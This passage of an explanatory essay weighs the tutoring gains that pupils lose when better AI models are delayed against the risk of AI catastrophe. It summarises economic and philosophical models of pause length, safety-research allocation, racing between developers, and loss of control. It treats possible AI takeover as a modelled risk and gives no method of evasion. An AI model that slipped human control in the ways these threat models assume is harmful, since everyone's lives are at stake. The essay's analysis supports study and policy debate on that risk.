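A total in pupil-SD doesn't show which pupils would lose from a delay. If better models followed the pattern in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, most of the postponed gain would have gone to pupils who were already ahead, so a delay would lower average learning without widening the gap within a class. If the main improvement were speech in Krio or Hausa, a delay would mostly hurt the weakest readers.

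The loss also depends on how long the delay lasts. A child who starts school at six in 2026 will be 20 in 2040, the AI Futures Project's date for superintelligence. If no better tutor arrived in those 14 years, pupils would lose 7 million pupil-SD under the 25% assumption, and they could not make it up later. But the project proposes slowing research, not stopping it, and any improvement that reached schools before 2040 would reduce the loss.

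## Weighing tutoring gains against the risks of AI

Lost learning and a chance that AI kills everyone have no common unit. Economists compare them in terms of income by asking how much of it people would give up to avoid a risk of death. This method leaves open questions that philosophers ask, such as whether people not yet born count and whether a gain matters more when it goes to someone poor.

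### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, offered a simple way to make the comparison in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which he first circulated as a working paper in 2023. Suppose AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, but also brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones asks how long people should keep using it. His reasoning runs as follows:

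1. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%.
2. The same year carries a 1% chance of ending everyone's life.
3. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Call this multiple *v*.
4. Continuing is worthwhile while 1% × *v* is less than 10%. At the start, 1% × 6 is only 6%, so people should go on.
5. As people grow richer, *v* rises, because they have more to live for and need extra consumption less. They should stop when *v* reaches 10.

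How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. *v* then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, and *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. *v* then reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, after four and a half years and a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, then 2% × 6 is 12%, and it is best never to start.

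Jones says plainly that he made up the risk figures. His aim was to find out which assumptions matter, and a second version of the model, with a single risk at the outset, makes this clearer. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting for each kind of benefit:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
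| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little extra risk, because well-being is already near its upper limit. Longer lives justify far more risk, because they directly offset the risk of death.

Tutoring mostly raises later earnings, so in a rich country it counts as a consumption gain and hardly changes the acceptable risk. It matters more in a poor country. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American.

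Jones's model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which he calls an important omission. Houlden (2024) added that option in *‘The AI Dilemma’*. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had kept it from finding the best choices, and that the corrected results favour a pause in some cases.

### Choosing when to launch

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about superintelligence, argues for a fairly quick launch in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that the launch kills everyone is *x*, launching lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400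 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

The result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 figure. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years of life instead of 40, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. Better schooling alone adds few years to anyone's life, so it could not justify risks anywhere near these limits.

When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually between zero and a few years. He often favors developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full release, because researchers can learn most once they have the system to test. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

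Counting only living people favours speed, though Bostrom wrote in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not defend that approach as the correct view. Counting future people can favour either caution or speed. When Jones gives the future more weight, with γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves death rates, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

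*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75% chance that people lose control of AI if development goes at full speed. In one plan, the company does only safety research for a year, then resumes development while still putting all its spare computing power into safety. The risk falls to 2% if the productivity of safety research matches Gan's central estimate, and to 8% if it is about two-thirds of that.

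This plan would be hard on schools because customers get no service for 30 months, a much harsher measure than Anthropic's training delay. If 10 million pupils would each have gained 0.20 SD a year, they would lose 5 million pupil-SD in that time. A milder plan, suited to a case where safety research is more productive, gives customers no service for seven and a half months and then about 39% of computing power. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years, compared with 13% under the first plan, and a risk of 8% remains. A regulator could also reserve a little computing power for tutoring, an option Gan does not model.

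### A break-even example

Tutoring can go into the same kind of calculation with invented numbers. Suppose a year's delay costs tutoring gains worth 0.1% of one year's world income, and a catastrophe would cost 30 years of world income. The delay pays on this count if

reduction in risk × 30 > 0.001

so the reduction must be more than 0.001 ÷ 30, or about 1 in 30,000.

Thirty years of income is a low estimate of the loss if everyone dies. It is roughly the present value of 40 years of income, discounted at 1.5% a year, so it values a year of life at no more than that year's income. Jones's figure for Americans is six times as high.

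The 0.1% probably overstates the benefit of tutoring. De Simone and colleagues' published estimate of lifetime earnings values one pupil-SD, a gain of one standard deviation for one pupil, at $32,000 to $52,000. If 10 million pupils wait a year for better models, they lose 0.5 million pupil-SD, worth $16 billion to $26 billion, or about 0.02% of a world income of roughly $100 trillion. Reaching 0.1% would take about 50 million pupils, or much better models than the example assumed.

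Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives two other values of a life that can be used to price a catastrophe. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, which implies a value of about 13 years of income per life. Jones doubts that the pandemic spending was optimal, but the lower value is useful because it reflects what people actually gave up.

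| Cost of a year's delay to tutoring, share of world income | Price of a catastrophe, in years of income | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.02% | 30 | 1 in 150,000 |
| 1% | 30 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 180 | 1 in 180,000 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1% | 13 | 1 in 1,300 |

Even the last row, where both inputs lean towards speed, requires a risk reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. On the first row's numbers, someone who puts the risk at 5% should accept the delay if it removes at least 1/1,500 of that risk. Someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should accept the delay only if it removes at least a third of the risk, and someone who puts it below 1 in 30,000 should never accept it.

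For anyone between the first two positions, the result depends on whether delay would lower or raise the risk. Suppose a person thinks a year's delay would either cut the risk by one percentage point or raise it by one. The delay is worthwhile if she puts the chance of a cut above 50.2%, so tutoring gains can change her mind only if she thinks the two outcomes are almost equally likely.

In most of Jones's scenarios, a society should spend at least 1% of its national income every year on reducing the risk, even without counting future generations. One percent is ten times the tutoring loss in the first row. A government that accepted his estimate should also accept the tutoring loss from a delay, as long as the delay reduced risk about as well as the spending would.

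### Whether delay lowers the risk

Advocates of speed can argue that slowing down raises the risk, and the models give them some support. Gan considers the case where safety research achieves nothing, so a slower company keeps each dangerous model in the world for longer and gains no protection. Capping research at 7.7% of computing power then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and making companies do their research with older models raises it by 16.8. These increases are 1,600 and 5,000 times the break-even figure. But even in this case, a 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster.

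All of these figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so their exact size means little. But they show how much a year of delay can raise or lower the risk, depending on when it comes and how the company uses it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more general case against stopping. If dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is also unsafe, and growth can reduce the danger by bringing protective technology sooner and making societies rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high. In the 2024 version, they list the main exceptions, such as very bad policy. The argument concerns technology as a whole, so it is weaker support for speeding up the one technology that causes the danger.

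Delay can also fail because rivals keep developing AI. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leading developer can pause alone for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it, and that the chance of a global catastrophe is still 29%. If both sides keep to a two-year pause, the chance is 6.7%. When Gan assumes that AI takes three years, rather than 18 months, to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts, these risks rise to 49% and 26.1%.

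*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, are workable alternatives to a race and carry much less catastrophic risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms and find that they will hold back without an agreement if the danger is great enough, safety work advances quickly enough and they earn enough in the meantime. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their AI systems can do. If the model is right, good income from today's products, including tutors, would give companies a reason to be patient.

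Bostrom lists many ways in which an AI pause could backfire. One that matters for schools is that badly designed rules could slow useful applications and add paperwork without addressing the real dangers. Pupils would then get the benefits of tutoring later, with no reduction in risk.

### What cannot wait and what cannot be undone

Those who favour speed also point out that tutoring is one benefit among many, of which health is the largest. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lose as many living people as a 0.76% chance of extinction would on average. That is more than 200 times the tutoring threshold. Adding tutoring raises the figure only from 0.757% to 0.760%, so the argument depends almost entirely on the medical benefits.

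It is also an upper limit, since cures would take time to reach patients. Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow the benefits of AI that falls just short of superintelligence.

The argument for urgency is that children grow older while they wait for better models, so they miss help they could have had at that age. The break-even example already includes this loss, since the 0.1% is what that year's pupils would miss by waiting.

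Lost schooling can be partly made up, unlike a lost life. Tamil Nadu's volunteers taught millions of children after the pandemic, and phone tutors reached children while their schools were shut. Recovery is never complete, and some pupils leave school before help arrives. But missing a gain may make little difference in adulthood, because gains fade. If pupils keep 65% of an advantage from one year to the next, as they did in Rajasthan, a gain made at 10 shrinks to about 3% of its size by 18. Anyone who uses this argument has to apply the same fading to the benefits of tutoring in general.

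Jones admits that his method may not capture the fact that humanity cannot recover from extinction. The method treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, but many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse.

Waiting also has value because it allows time to learn about AI before taking steps that cannot be reversed. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning about a technology by scaling it up, which is irreversible, from learning by letting time pass, which postpones the gains. They show that a cap on how fast a technology may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the next generation of AI is catastrophic, and that a year of study would have a 50% chance of revealing the danger if it exists. Waiting a year would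 then avoid a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is 15 times the break-even figure.

Whether pupils can keep their AI tutors during such a wait depends on where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger comes from developing technology, not from using it, so firms that stop developing add no further risk and still profit from what they have built. The caution side's claim that schools can get the benefits from existing models fits this case. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from using a capable AI system, so stopping development would not remove that part. For a maths tutor that runs on a model from 2024 or 2025, though, that part is presumably tiny.

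### Whose gains and whose risk

World income is a poor measure of gains that go to poor people, because it counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. Suppose the poorer half of humanity receives a tenth of world income and gets all the tutoring gains. Gains worth 0.1% of world income would then be worth 1% of that half's income. If a catastrophe would cost each person 30 years of income, a delay benefits the poorer half only if it cuts the risk by more than 1 in 3,000. The richer half lose nothing by waiting for better tutors, so any cut in the risk makes a delay worthwhile for them.

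If the gains go to the richer half instead, the richer half's break-even is about 1 in 27,000, while the poorer half gains nothing from faster tutoring and bears the same risk of extinction. The trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where stronger pupils gained most, are only a partial warning of this, because even the stronger pupils in those schools are mostly poor by world standards.

Many philosophers hold that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching advanced AI earlier, because people who are poor, old or sick have less to lose and more to gain. Giving extra weight to poor people's tutoring gains but not to their lives exaggerates the case for speed. Bostrom's argument also depends on the benefits of successful AI reaching people who are worse off. He grants that citizens of the leading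 countries may benefit more, but sets that question aside.

Those who could slow AI down may not give poor pupils much weight. A commenter in the same online discussion observes that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. Companies may not even weigh the risk well for themselves. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race towards AI that matches people even though reaching it leaves them worse off on average. A company's haste is therefore weak evidence that the benefits are worth the risk.

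The sharpest objection to Bostrom comes from Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!*, which criticizes him for saying nothing about getting consent from the people whose lives are at stake. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, Bostrom's 97% is a poor guide to what they want.

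American opinion on the pace of AI leans towards Haggstrom's view. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center in February 2026 that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly. But Americans are a small and rich part of the majority he has in mind. By Jones's reasoning, people in poorer countries might accept more risk for the same growth, so a world vote would not necessarily favour a slower pace.
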